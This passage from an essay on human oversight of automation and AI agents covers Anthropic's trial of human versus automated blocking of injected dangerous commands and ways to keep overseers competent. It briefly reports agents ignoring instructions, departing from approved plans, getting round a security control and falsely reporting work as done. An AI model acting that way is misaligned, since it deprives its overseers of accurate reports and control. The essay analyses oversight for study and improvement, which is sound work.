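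These figures can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. A later trial tested that more directly. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one of its commands with a dangerous one. Hyrax, a software site, reports that the testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 per cent), while an automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from roughly 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

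Fatigue clearly matters, but it can't explain most of the failures, since even people who had just started missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may not have read the commands, or may have read them without seeing the danger. The trial doesn't distinguish carelessness from lack of skill, and the two would need different remedies.

The testers did have some judgement. Ordinary users approve 97 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If the testers likewise refused only 3 per cent of safe commands, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one. That would make them about as good at telling the two apart as the partly trained nurse on Ana's ward. Anthropic used the trial to justify a new default in a product it sells, and people may take less care in a paid test than with their own files. Still,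 the testers would have to improve enormously with better motivation to come near the checker's performance.

People look much more carefully at plans than at individual requests. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3 per cent of individual requests. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in a session but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This is a sensible division of labour, since users know what they want even when they don't know how to get it, but the agent can still issue a bad command while carrying out a good plan.

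Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what goes wrong when people delegate to agents. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described a failure, which they sorted into 23 types. In the most common type, the agent kept running without making progress. Other agents ignored explicit instructions, departed from an approved plan, or reported work they hadn't done. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

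The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five types. The types they considered most serious also tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice, such as an agent getting round a security control. This is worrying, but the researchers didn't test whether users could actually spot the failures, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type.

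Participants who reported experiencing a failure thought it was easier to notice than other participants did. They may have learned what to look for, or many of the others may have experienced the same failure but not reported it because they didn't notice it. The reports also depend on memory, and only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure when the researchers asked for one before showing them any examples.

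### When the machine is better than its overseer

Some overseers were never as good as the machine and never will be. Bainbridge considered this a more serious irony than the difficulty of staying alert. A plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. When human judgement isn't good enough to make the decisions, Bainbridge wrote, the person monitoring the computer "has been given an impossible task".

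That is true when overseers check each decision by making it again, but checking a result can take much less skill than producing it. A patient can tell whether she can walk on her new hip without knowing how to replace one. Tomašev and colleagues use "verifiability" to mean how easily a task's result can be checked. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so it hardly matters who wrote it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so it requires either expensive oversight or a delegate one has good reason to trust.

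For tasks in between, second-order competence can supply some of what the overseer lacks. The hospital director could start by testing the dosing system on old charts for which pharmacists have agreed the right dose. The director can count the mistakes without knowing any pharmacology, but needs to make sure that the charts include difficult patients. This method stops working when a machine is better than every available expert, because nobody can supply the correct answers to check it against. The director would then have to rely on what happens to patients afterwards, which takes longer to find out and depends on much besides the dose.

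*Sampling* can show whether the system is getting worse. Suppose the system releases 1,000 doses a week and a pharmacist checks 50 of them, chosen at random. If 2 per cent of doses are wrong, she will find about four errors in four weeks. If the error rate triples, she will find about 12. The director could call the developer whenever the pharmacist finds ten or more in four weeks. That rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than one in a hundred four-week periods and would catch the tripling about three times in four. But patients whose doses the pharmacist did not check would get no protection until someone acted on the alarm.

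*Comparing independent answers* takes even less skill. Ana can't calculate a dose, but she can see that one program recommends 10 milligrams and another recommends 40, and ring the pharmacist. But two programs may make the same mistake, for example if both use the same mistyped weight. If each gets 20 doses in 1,000 wrong and they share ten of those errors, a comparison would miss half of each program's mistakes.

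Anthropic's trial allows a rough check of how independent people are from an automated checker. Unless, a software vendor, reports in *Approval is not oversight* that the checker blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that the checker would have allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker would have allowed it | Total |
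|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been equally good at spotting every kind of dangerous command, so the ones the checker missed seem to have been harder for people too, making them less useful as second overseers.

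*Assisted critique* means having another person or program look for mistakes and explain them to the overseer. If a program reports that a dose was calculated for a weight of 80 kilograms but the patient weighs 50, Ana can check both numbers. If it reports that the dose doesn't account for how slowly the patient's kidneys clear the drug, she again has to trust an expert she can't assess. The critic helps only when it reduces a hard question to one the overseer can answer. Mittal and colleagues similarly suggest that software should show users evidence of what an agent did, such as screenshots or short recordings, so that they don't have to rely on the agent's own report.

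Even an overseer with a good reason to object may keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues describe how large differences in experience and authority can discourage junior staff in aviation and medicine from raising concerns. They worry that an AI delegate may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request. An unskilled overseer who knows that the machine is nearly always right could easily be reluctant to challenge it, too.

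### Practice, certificates and narrower jobs

Practising without automation is the most direct way to restore an overseer's competence. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has reminded airlines to include manual flying in regular simulator training and, when appropriate, on real flights. But pilots avoid flying manually on real flights partly because they fear setting off the alerts that airlines use to monitor flight data, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Most pilots in the survey also thought simulator training wasn't enough.

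In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, far more practice than most overseers could hope for, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, working unaided some of the time wasn't enough to prevent it. The doctors may have lacked feedback, since a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out that day. Bainbridge thought people learn through both use and feedback. To provide both, the hospital could have its pharmacist work out 20 doses a night before seeing the machine's answers. In the morning, a colleague could go over with her any answers that differed from the machine's.

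Leaving people part of the job can also keep them alert. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* (2025) compared simulated flights by 24 cadet pilots. When the cadets controlled the engine thrust themselves, they were less drowsy and reacted faster than on fully automated flights, with no significant increase in workload. The study didn't test whether this also preserves skill over the years.

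Certification can show that an overseer never had the skill or has lost it, and the prospect of a test may persuade people to practise, but it doesn't restore competence by itself. A certificate needs an expiry date, since a pharmacist who passes this year may be much worse in five years. The test should also resemble the job. A pharmacist who does well on 20 charts in a quiet room, knowing that some of them are wrong, may still miss the one wrong dose in a long night of correct ones. The hospital could test for this by occasionally planting a wrong dose on her screen, with a block that stops it from reaching a patient. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures make operators distrust the system, so the hospital would need to tell her afterwards which errors it had planted.

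A narrower mandate reduces the need for competence, as a maximum dose does on Ana's ward. A company could similarly let an agent draft emails but not send them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade. Anthropic's automated checker also reduces the skill needed at the moment of approval, though someone has to keep testing the checker.

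Tomašev and colleagues also propose assigning tasks according to what the delegate has been shown to do well, and adjusting oversight to the task. Suppose the dosing system has an excellent record with adults with healthy kidneys and a poor one with everyone else. The hospital could let it dose those adults on its own and send all other doses to the pharmacist. She would check far fewer doses, and the difficult ones would keep her in practice. She would lose practice on routine cases, though, and Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The proposal is a framework that has not been tested as a remedy, and it depends on someone measuring what the system can do.

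Hospitals could apply the same principle to overseers, who are delegates too. Before relying on the pharmacist, the hospital would measure how many wrong doses she catches at both the start and the end of a shift. It would then give her only as many doses to review as she can handle.

All this costs money, and will still do so as machines improve. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. A hospital that bought a dosing system to save pharmacists' time may be reluctant to pay them to practise work the machine already does well. If it won't pay for that practice, it should restrict the machine to patients for whom a fixed limit and a phone call give enough protection.
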